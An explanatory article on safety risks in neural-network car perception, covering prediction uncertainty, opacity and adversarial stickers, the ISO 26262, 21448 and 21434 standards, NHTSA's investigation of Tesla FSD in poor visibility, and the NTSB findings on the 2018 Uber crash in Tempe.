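# Prediction uncertainty, opacity and adversarial vulnerability as separate safety risks in automotive perception

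## How cars perceive the road, and three ways the networks can be unsafe

Automotive perception is the part of a car's driving software that turns sensor data into a description of the road, including where the lanes run, what objects are nearby and how fast they are moving. In cars with driver assistance or automated driving, neural networks produce much of this description. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training algorithm adjusts these values using labelled examples, such as camera images in which people have marked every pedestrian, until the network's outputs match the labels, so engineers do not write the network's rules by hand. A perception network is a neural network trained in this way to process camera, radar or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses).

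Three properties of these networks worry safety engineers. A network's confidence in its output can be wrong, which gives the rest of the car a poor estimate of the uncertainty. Networks are also opaque, meaning that nobody can inspect one and tell what it has learned. And they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which a small deliberate change to a scene, such as a sticker on a sign, can make a network err. Any of these can lead to a car driving through a stop sign, but they have different causes and remedies, and the industry's safety standards divide risks into categories that fit the networks rather badly.

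### From the sensor to the brakes

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) describe a typical design for a system that keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes on a highway in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Cameras behind the windshield record images, and radars around the car measure the range, angle and speed of objects. Each type of sensor partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. A single camera measures distance unreliably and performs poorly in low visibility or low contrast. Radar measures distance and speed directly but cannot detect the lettering on a sign.

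Sensor fusion combines radar and camera data, for example by taking an object's speed from the radar and its type from the camera, to build a map of everything around the car at one instant. A tracker then follows each object over time and predicts where it will go. The tracker may also estimate the probability that the object exists, updating it with every new measurement. Other algorithms place the car in its lane and mark which areas are free, with "unknown" as a possible label. Planning software uses the resulting model to choose a path and a speed, which the steering and brakes carry out. In this design the planner does not normally work from the raw image, so if perception leaves the stop sign out of the model, the planner will not plan a stop for it.

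The network at the camera end is usually an object detector. For every object it finds, it outputs a box (the position in the image), a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors compute the score with a function called softmax. The network first produces a raw value z for each of its K classes, and softmax turns the values into scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

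The scores are all positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Engineers set a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the software discards every detection below it. A low threshold lets through more phantom objects, which can make the car brake unnecessarily, while a high one drops more real objects. The score also decides which box survives when a detector draws several overlapping boxes around one object. An error in the score can therefore make the software discard a real object before the tracker receives it.

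The consequences of such an error depend on who is supposed to notice it. The industry sorts vehicles into levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) reproduces the division of duties in its standard ISO 21448. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and step in. At Level 3, the system watches the road, and a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, within the limited conditions its maker has specified. Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving.

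At Level 2, the driver is therefore responsible for catching a missed stop sign. At Level 3, the driver may reasonably look elsewhere until the car requests a takeover, which it can do only if it detects a problem. A network that misses the sign without any drop in confidence gives the car no reason to make that request. Level 2 is vulnerable to driver inattention, and ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free system with known perception problems. A camera that monitors the driver may catch this, but it can fail too. Harm then requires an inattentive driver and two separate perception errors at the same time.

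### Uncertainty

Engineers want a detector's confidence score to equal its chance of being right, so that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Calibration is the degree to which this holds. A perfectly calibrated detector satisfies P(correct | score = p) = p for every p, but the softmax formula does not guarantee this. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at the supplier Bosch, note in their catalogue *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that networks typically need a separate calibration step, and that calibration degrades on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

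Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself. If a truck hides half of a sign, or motion blurs it, the image lacks detail that more training cannot restore. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned. A network that has had few examples of wheelchair users may do badly on them, and more examples can help. Engineers can train a single network to estimate its aleatoric uncertainty alongside its prediction. Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes an extra step, such as running the same image through the network several times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the answers vary.

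Neither method captures the uncertainty that arises when an object on the road belongs to none of the network's classes, which safety engineers call ontological uncertainty. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. The softmax score may give no warning, because it depends only on the differences between the classes' raw values. If three classes have raw values of 5, 1 and 1, the top class scores about 0.96. If all three values are ten lower, at −5, −9 and −9, as might happen with an object that resembles nothing in the training data, the top class still scores about 0.96. The score only compares the known classes with each other, so it cannot show that an object belongs to none of them. Many detectors add a "background" class to reduce the problem, but they learn it from the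 same limited data.

### Opacity

A programmer who writes a sign detector by hand might have it look for red octagons, and a colleague could read the code and object that a dirty sign is not red. A trained network has no comparable rules to read. Abrecht and colleagues call this "incomprehensibility" and attribute it to two causes. First, the network builds its own features from raw pixels during training, and most of them are counterintuitive to people. Second, it combines these features through many artificial neurons with non-linear steps in between, which obscures how any feature contributes to the output.

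Although opacity does not itself make a car miss a sign, it prevents engineers from explaining why a network errs or predicting which other scenes will cause the same error. They must therefore evaluate the network largely through statistical tests, as a black box. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, raises the legal concern that opacity also hinders audits before a car goes on sale and makes it harder to settle liability after a crash.

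The meanings of "interpretability" and "explainability" vary. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, point out that AI researchers often reserve "interpretability" for models that are transparent by construction, and "explainability" for explanations produced afterwards for models that are not. Safety papers and standards tend to use "explainability" for the whole subject. In practice, many researchers also use "interpretability methods" for any techniques that help find out what a network has learned or why it gave an output. This broad usage is convenient for driving, where nearly all the networks are not transparent by construction.

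### Adversarial vulnerability

Perception networks are brittle, which means their output can change a great deal when the meaning of a scene hasn't changed. Abrecht and colleagues list changes in lighting, weather and sensor noise as natural causes. They also count flicker as brittleness. In flicker, a detector finds an object in one video frame, loses it in the next and finds it again, though the scene has barely changed.

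An adversarial example exploits the same weakness on purpose. The attacker starts from an image x with the correct label y and searches for a change δ that makes the network's error as large as possible, while keeping δ within limits, such as the area of a sticker:

find the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y)

Here f is the network and L is the loss, the measure of error that the network is trained to reduce. The attacker raises L by altering the scene, without changing the network. A person looking at the altered sign would still read "stop". According to JRC, attackers can design such attacks without knowing the network's inner design, by watching its outputs.

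Dirt lands on signs at random, and most patterns of dirt have little effect on a detector. An attacker instead searches for the rare pattern that has a large effect. A low error rate on ordinary dirty signs is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform against a sign altered by an attacker.

### Why a standard built around faults was not enough

For ordinary car electronics, the industry relies on ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip, a broken wire or a bug in the braking software. It assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked, and does not cover the nominal performance of the electronics.

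A perception network can break that assumption even when the hardware is healthy. The camera and processor can work correctly and the software can match its design, yet the network still fails to detect a stop sign. ISO 21448 covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and ISO lists machine learning among the technologies that make it relevant. A preliminary version in 2019 covered Levels 1 and 2, and the 2022 standard covers all levels of driving automation. ISO concedes that a network's weaknesses could be regarded as systematic faults of the older kind, but treats them separately because they require different measures. That seems right, since repairing a fault can't give the network an ability it never had.

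A third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attacks. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics without prescribing particular technology. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. These boundaries may change. In July 2024 ISO marked the part of ISO 26262 that deals with hazard analysis for revision, and in October 2025 it did the same for ISO 21448.

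### One missed stop sign, step by step

ISO 21448 describes an accident that happens without a system fault as a chain of cause and effect. Abrecht and colleagues add the source of the system's weakness to the start of the chain, and illustrate the full chain with a type of stop sign that is new to the network.

1. The source: the training data contained no similar signs.
2. The functional insufficiency: the network cannot reliably recognise such signs. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in the technical performance of a system that otherwise works. It can sit in the car for years without effect.
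3. The triggering condition: the car approaches a junction that has one of these signs. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that activates the insufficiency.
4. The wrong output, or "output insufficiency" in ISO's vocabulary: the network does not report a stop sign.
5. The hazardous behaviour: the car does not stop.

A car that fails to stop causes harm only if another car is crossing and nobody regains control in time. The car can also behave correctly despite a wrong output, for example if the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for a different sign that also requires a stop.

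Abrecht and colleagues argue against working directly on the wrong output, even though that is what engineers can measure, because very different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. Three versions of the missed sign show how much the remedies can differ.

Suppose first that fog hides the sign, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Training on foggy images helps only if some trace of the sign reaches the camera. Most of the useful remedies are outside the network. Confidence should fall as visibility falls, so that the car can slow down or hand control to the driver. A map can list the sign, or the maker can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

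Now suppose the air is clear, but nearly all the stop signs in the training data stood next to a white line across the road, and the network has come to depend on the line. After a road crew resurfaces a junction but before anyone repaints the line, the network misses a stop sign in plain view. Neither a sharper camera nor slowing down in poor visibility would help, because the sign is already easy to see. Developers have to discover the shortcut, either with an interpretability method or with test images that vary the line and the sign independently, and then retrain the network on data in which the two are not correlated. Because the network is opaque, nobody noticed the dependence during development, and nobody can be sure it was the only one. ISO 21448 classes such cases as unknown hazardous scenarios, and the specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed thought developers were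 unlikely ever to eliminate all of these.

In the last version, someone has designed a sticker for the sign. Foggy images and repainted lines are irrelevant here. Engineers can add attacked images to the training data, which is called adversarial training, but an attacker, unlike fog, can respond by designing a new sticker against the retrained network. A source of information that the sticker doesn't affect, such as the map or another sensor, is harder to get around.

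Some remedies address more than one of these risks. A map entry for the stop sign would help in all three cases, though the map may lack temporary signs, and Abrecht and colleagues observe that combining sensors helps with both uncertainty and brittleness. But an engineer who knew only that the car had missed a stop sign could easily spend a year working on the wrong remedy.

It is also unclear which standard covers the sticker. Abrecht and colleagues treat an adversarial patch as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from that standard and assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, but ISO 21448 does cover the influence of the car's surroundings, including passive infrastructure. A sticker on a sign is part of those surroundings and may also be an attack. If a child put the same pattern there for fun, the pixels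 and the crash would be identical, but the incident would fall more clearly under ISO 21448.

### HARA and TARA

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the ISO 26262 procedure for deciding how much safety effort a function needs. Engineers define the system, work out which malfunctions could be dangerous in which driving situations, and rate each combination on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* summarises these as severity of injury (S0 to S3), probability of exposure to the situation (E0 to E4) and controllability by the driver (C0 to C3). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). If none of the ratings is zero, a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower sums require only ordinary quality management. For example, a fault that makes a driverless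 city car ignore stop signs is rated ASIL D, because it could cause a fatal crash (S3), junctions come up on almost every trip (E4) and nobody can intervene (C3). With an attentive driver who can usually brake in time (C2), the level drops to C. Each hazard then yields a safety goal, such as "the car stops where a sign requires it", which inherits the hazard's ASIL. If several hazards share a goal, it takes the strictest level among them. Becker and colleagues use one list of hazards for both faults and fault-free failures, but they assign ASILs only to the faults. For a weakness such as a network's blind spot, ISO 21448 relies on an acceptance criterion, for example a maximum accident rate per kilometre that developers derive from traffic statistics.

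Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the ISO/SAE 21434 counterpart to HARA. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) sets out its terms. Analysts begin with an asset, which is something of value such as the data that perception passes to planning, and the property that needs protection, here the data's integrity. A damage scenario describes the harm to road users if that property is lost, and analysts rate its impact from negligible to severe. A threat scenario describes how the loss could happen, and an attack path lists the deliberate actions that would cause it, such as designing a sticker, printing it and fixing it to a sign. Analysts rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer then avoids, reduces,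 shares or retains the risk. Feasibility takes the place of exposure in HARA, but it measures effort rather than frequency because an attacker can choose the place and time.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for rating attack feasibility. One of its example methods adds up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the values. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. For illustration, an expert (6 points) might need up to six months (17) and specialised equipment (4) to develop a sticker attack on a commercial car, using public information (0) and unlimited access to a car of the same model (0). The total is 27, so feasibility is very low. Once the expert publishes the recipe, a proficient attacker (3) might need only a week (1) and a colour printer (0). The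 total is then 4, so feasibility is high. Breier and Hou criticise the same jump in ratings of attacks on car electronics, where the rating can move from one end of the scale to the other without any change to the car.

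## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

A camera-based car can cope with fog if its software detects the loss of visibility early enough to slow down or alert the driver. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails to detect such losses in time. FSD works on highways and city streets, but despite its name it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must be ready to take over. Tesla now calls it "FSD (Supervised)".

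### From four crashes to 3.2 million cars

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024 after receiving four crash reports under its standing order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In each crash, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of poor visibility because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

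On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes and still one death, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reports that the agency must complete this stage before it can proceed to a recall. The agency can also close the case without a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives 18 months as the typical limit for this stage, so the analysis would be due by September 2027.

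NHTSA also changed its definition of the problem. In 2024 it was investigating a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". In 2026 it defined the alleged defect as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to "detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A car that drives badly in fog but warns its driver in time would fit the 2024 description but not the 2026 one. The investigation is now mainly about whether the software detects that the cameras are impaired, and less about how well the cameras work in poor visibility.

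### How a car can detect that its cameras are blinded

Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, and installed it on new and existing cars through a software update. The system checks whether the camera images are still usable. NHTSA counts only conditions that a car cannot compensate for, such as thick fog, dust clouds and a low sun. This excludes ordinary rain, darkness and some bright light, which wipers, headlights and exposure adjustments can handle.

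An ordinary object detector's confidence scores are a poor substitute for such a system, because an object the detector misses gets no score at all. If glare washes out the back of a truck, the detector's output can be the same as for an empty road. Some other part of the software has to mark that area as unreadable. In a car with radar, a disagreement between the sensors can reveal the problem, for example when the radar detects something 80 metres ahead and the camera network finds nothing there. A camera-only car has to detect the problem from the images alone.

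The software must then act on that judgement in time. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asks separately how long the software takes to recognise the condition after the obscured area comes into view, to decide whether FSD should stay engaged, to alert the driver and, if FSD disengages, to hand over control, perhaps after slowing the car. NHTSA also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise at all.

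Every delay uses up road. Suppose that visibility drops when the car is a distance D from a stationary obstacle, and that the car keeps its speed v until the driver brakes. The driver can stop in time only if

D ≥ v(t_r + t_w + t_d) + v²/(2a)

where t_r is the time the software takes to recognise the problem, t_w the time from recognition to warning, t_d the time the driver takes to respond, and a the deceleration under hard braking. For illustration, take a speed of 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, and a deceleration of 7 m/s². The car covers 75 metres before the driver brakes and another 64 metres before it stops. It therefore needs 139 metres even if the software responds instantly, and each second of delay in the software adds 30 metres. An alert that sounds one second before impact leaves less than half the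 braking distance, even for a driver who reacts at once.

Recognising glare, fog or dust is itself a prediction problem. NHTSA names two Tesla components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how much data Tesla used to train and test each, and how many of the examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust. This wording suggests that both are trained classifiers, with the usual weaknesses. Glare causes aleatoric uncertainty about the road, but a failsafe trained on few examples of dust would also have epistemic uncertainty about whether dust is present.

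NHTSA also asks for each component's counts of correct and incorrect decisions. From these it could calculate the miss rate, the share of degraded scenes that the failsafe passed as clear. The miss rate depends on the threshold at which the software raises an alert, which NHTSA also requests. A more sensitive threshold detects more fog but produces more false alerts, which drivers may learn to ignore. Tesla also has a reason to avoid needless braking. NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas for four years before closing that case, also on 2 July, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In the visibility case, NHTSA asks whether any changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility also made the software miss more real hazards.

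### What NHTSA found in the crashes

When NHTSA upgraded the case, it published its findings so far in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes involved each failure.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where FSD again detected no problem or warned the driver too late. In each crash, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many of these crashes there were or whether the total of nine includes them, though its table attributes two of the nine to the manufacturer.

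Losing a vehicle and never detecting it are different engineering problems. If a tracker has followed a car for several seconds and the car vanishes from the images, the disappearance is evidence that something is wrong with the view. The software could then slow down and assume for a while that the car is still there. If the cameras never picked up the car, the software has no such evidence and would have reason to be cautious only if it judged the image quality to be poor.

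The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA notes this sequence but does not say that the report led to the update. When NHTSA upgraded the case almost two years later, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. An earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it, because the driver may still respond too late. By Tesla's estimate, the update therefore might have prevented at most three crashes and would have made no difference to the other six. This is probably one reason why NHTSA's concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

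The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Poor labelling can also make the problem harder to fix, because engineers who cannot reliably find the glare crashes in their records will struggle to build a test set of them.

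There is also a selection effect in the findings. If FSD recognises a fog bank in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash and so no crash report. Late or missing alerts will therefore be common among crashes even if the system works on most foggy drives. Nine crashes are enough to show that the system may have a dangerous gap, but not how often it misses fog. The mileage figures that NHTSA has requested for each driving mode would be much better evidence of that.

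### Tesla's defence

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described what NHTSA summarises as a breakthrough "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements, before the usual processing turns them into a picture for people. This could plausibly help, because the processing can flatten bright areas in which the sensor still recorded some contrast. But the approach cannot recover detail where light has saturated the sensor, or restore light from a vehicle that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, concerns only glare.

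NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim, a list of the hardware and software versions that have the capability, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla may have good answers, but it hasn't made any public.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that adding radar makes a car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar now reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument has some merit, since software that receives conflicting data from two sensors can rely on the wrong one. But the argument is weakest in glare and fog, where the camera's data may be useless. Musk conceded in the same exchange that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, and said that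 no such radar existed. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla, replies that such radars are now widely available.

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, the agency calls the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. It has requested the emails, meeting notes and test records behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. The title is consistent with that inference, but it would also fit one engineer's argument that colleagues later rebutted. The contents are not public, so outsiders can conclude only that NHTSA has read the document and wants more information.

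Tesla's remaining defence is that the driver is responsible. According to World Auto Forum's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, Tesla has told NHTSA that its owner's manual says the car is not autonomous and instructs drivers to remain vigilant.

### Why the driver does not make up for a missing warning

This defence is partly convincing, because a driver who is watching the road can see fog and low sun without a computer's warning, and could slow down or take over at once.

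A driver who can see the fog still cannot see how much it degrades the camera images. The cameras sit in different places from the driver's eyes, so the sun may blind one and not the other. FSD may also have driven through glare successfully many times before, in which case the driver will reasonably take the absence of an alert to mean that it is working this time too. Poor camera visibility is dangerous mainly when the software does not recognise it, because nothing then prompts the car to slow down and ask for help, or the driver to take over.

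An attentive driver may discover the problem only when the car fails to brake. If FSD normally brakes gently for stopped traffic, at 3 m/s², a car travelling at 30 metres per second has to begin braking 150 metres away. A driver who notices at that point that the car is not slowing, and takes 2.5 seconds to respond, has 75 metres left and needs 64 to stop. The car would cover the remaining 11 metres in about a third of a second at its original speed, so a driver who noticed one second later, after glancing at a phone, would hit the traffic.

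Safety engineers give a hazard a lower risk rating when they expect an attentive driver to step in, which is how the ignored stop signs dropped from ASIL D to C. A system that warns too late undermines the basis for that lower rating, but the maker may still count the driver as a safeguard. If the maker could not rely on a driver, it would at least have to design the car to slow down or stop by itself.

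NHTSA treats FSD's driver warnings as part of the safety system and has asked about their design from the start. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it asked how each alert "manages the conveyed confidence of the system", meaning the impression the driver gets of how well FSD can handle the situation. This impression can be wrong even when the network's internal scores are right. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla might have had a sensible reason, such as too many false alarms, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a silent yellow message.

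Tesla's marketing also shapes the impression of what FSD can do. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla to revisit its communications because its public statements conflicted with its manuals, as Krisher reported in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can* (2024). The July 2026 letter lists 15 later or similar examples and includes a question about whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk told a user who asked about texting while using FSD that it was possible "depending on context of surrounding traffic". A texting driver takes longer to respond. If t_d rises from 2.5 to 4 seconds, the car in the earlier example needs another 45 metres.

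### The case in December 2026

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. The company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the alert thresholds. The original deadline still applied to the rest, including those about the timing of each stage and the failsafes' error counts. No public version of the answers seems to have appeared by early December, and NHTSA had apparently neither sought a recall nor closed the case, so the defect remains an allegation.

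Much of the evidence may stay secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the marked parts of its first answers. It argued that they described in detail how FSD works in reduced visibility, and that competitors could use them to improve their own cars. Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of a later response, so the public can read only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in federal records also limit what the public can learn about other deaths, which are not known to involve poor visibility.

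The most important missing information is the network's internal confidence just before each crash, because several different failures would look the same to the driver. The failsafe may have rated a glare-filled image as clear, in which case Tesla needs better training data or another sensor. It may have given a doubtful rating just short of the alert threshold, in which case lowering the threshold could be enough. Or it may have detected the problem in time but the alert logic held back the warning, which would be an ordinary software problem. Tesla may be able to distinguish these failures from its logs, but outside researchers cannot, so they have to study calibration and out-of-distribution inputs on detectors they can run themselves.

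## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the problem of false alarms

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a test route while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published a timeline of what the perception software did in the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

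The Uber car detected Herzberg in plenty of time to stop. The road was dry, the street lights were on and the car reported no sensor failures. In Tesla's crashes in glare and fog, by contrast, the cameras may not have been able to see at all.

### The last six seconds

The car carried a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the steady deceleration that would have stopped the car short of her. It is calculated from the recorded speeds and positions as v²/2d, ignoring brake response time.

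| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.1 |
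| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths it predicted for her conflicted with the car's, so it did not plan to brake for her. It then planned to steer around her to the right, but within 0.3 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed slightly only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

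### How a change of class erased her movement

ATG's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The software assigned the goal based on the object's class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave no goal to an object classed as "other". The tracking history was the list of places where the software had already detected the object.

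Estimating a velocity takes at least two positions, since v ≈ (x₂ − x₁)/(t₂ − t₁). Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, which left it with one position and no velocity. This is why "stationary" appears repeatedly in the table. When a class lasted a little longer, the software combined a very short history with the goal and predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. For illustration, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 0.4 metres sideways in 0.3 seconds, which is weak evidence against the assumption that a vehicle will stay in its lane. In the 4.1 seconds before the car planned to steer around her, the same person would move 5.7 metres, more than the width of a lane on that street. The software had detected this movement but discarded the earlier positions at each class change, so its uncertainty about her class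 led it to predict her path wrongly.

The NTSB does not explain why the class kept changing. In one passage it links the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk, but it doesn't say how the location could have affected the classifier. People pushing bicycles across a road may have been rare in the training data, which would make the uncertainty epistemic, but the report includes neither the training data nor any confidence scores. The changes resemble the flickering detections that Abrecht and colleagues count as brittleness, except that here the class changed.

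A steady "pedestrian" label might not have been enough either. ATG's design did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed velocity, and only while the label stayed the same. Better confidence scores would not have closed this gap in the specification. ATG knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and the operators routinely encountered them.

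### Planning for several possibilities

*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) observes that most forecasting methods keep only an object's most likely class, and warns that this can be disastrous when the class is uncertain. Its method uses all the class probabilities. In its experiments, this improved predictions for misclassified objects without reducing overall accuracy or adding computational complexity.

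The chance that an object will enter the car's lane is then a sum over all the classes:

P(enters lane) = Σ P(class) × P(enters lane | class)

Suppose that 3.9 seconds before impact the software had rated Herzberg as 50% likely to be a vehicle, 20% a bicycle, 15% a pedestrian and 15% something else. Suppose also that the chance of entering the lane was 1% for a vehicle, 10% for a bicycle, 80% for a pedestrian at that spot and 20% for an unknown object. Weighted by the class probabilities, the overall chance of her entering the lane would be 17.5%. A planner that considered only the most likely class, vehicle, would use 1%.

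The car did not yet need an emergency stop, which a 17.5% risk might not justify. Braking at 2.7 m/s², about as hard as for ordinary stopped traffic, would have been enough, and the car could have released the brakes if the object had turned out to be following its lane. *CoPlanner* (2025) calls this kind of plan a contingency policy, in which the car follows one short-term path that suits every plausible future and commits to a plan for a particular future only later. The survey *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the field is moving towards hybrids of such branching plans and ready-made fallback manoeuvres, but that obstacles to practical use remain.

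A car can't slow down every time its software is uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes ranking uncertainties by estimating how much the car's plan would improve if each were resolved. In the Tempe crash, it mattered a great deal whether the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but little whether it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, because it predicted that both would stay in the left lane.

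However, keeping several hypotheses helps only if the right one is among them. If the classifier had given "pedestrian" almost no probability, or the predictor had still assumed that nobody crosses outside a crosswalk, the sum would have stayed low. Keeping her past positions would have been more robust, because her sideways movement was informative whatever label the classifier gave her.

ATG made that change after the crash, and also had the software consider that pedestrians might intend to cross anywhere. When ATG ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash. This result is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because ATG ran the simulation itself and knew which crash the software had to avoid. According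 to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version also contained other changes, so the result cannot show how much the retained history contributed.

### One second without braking

The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. ATG had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the "jerk" limit). In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. ATG told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The operator heard no alert when the one-second delay began.

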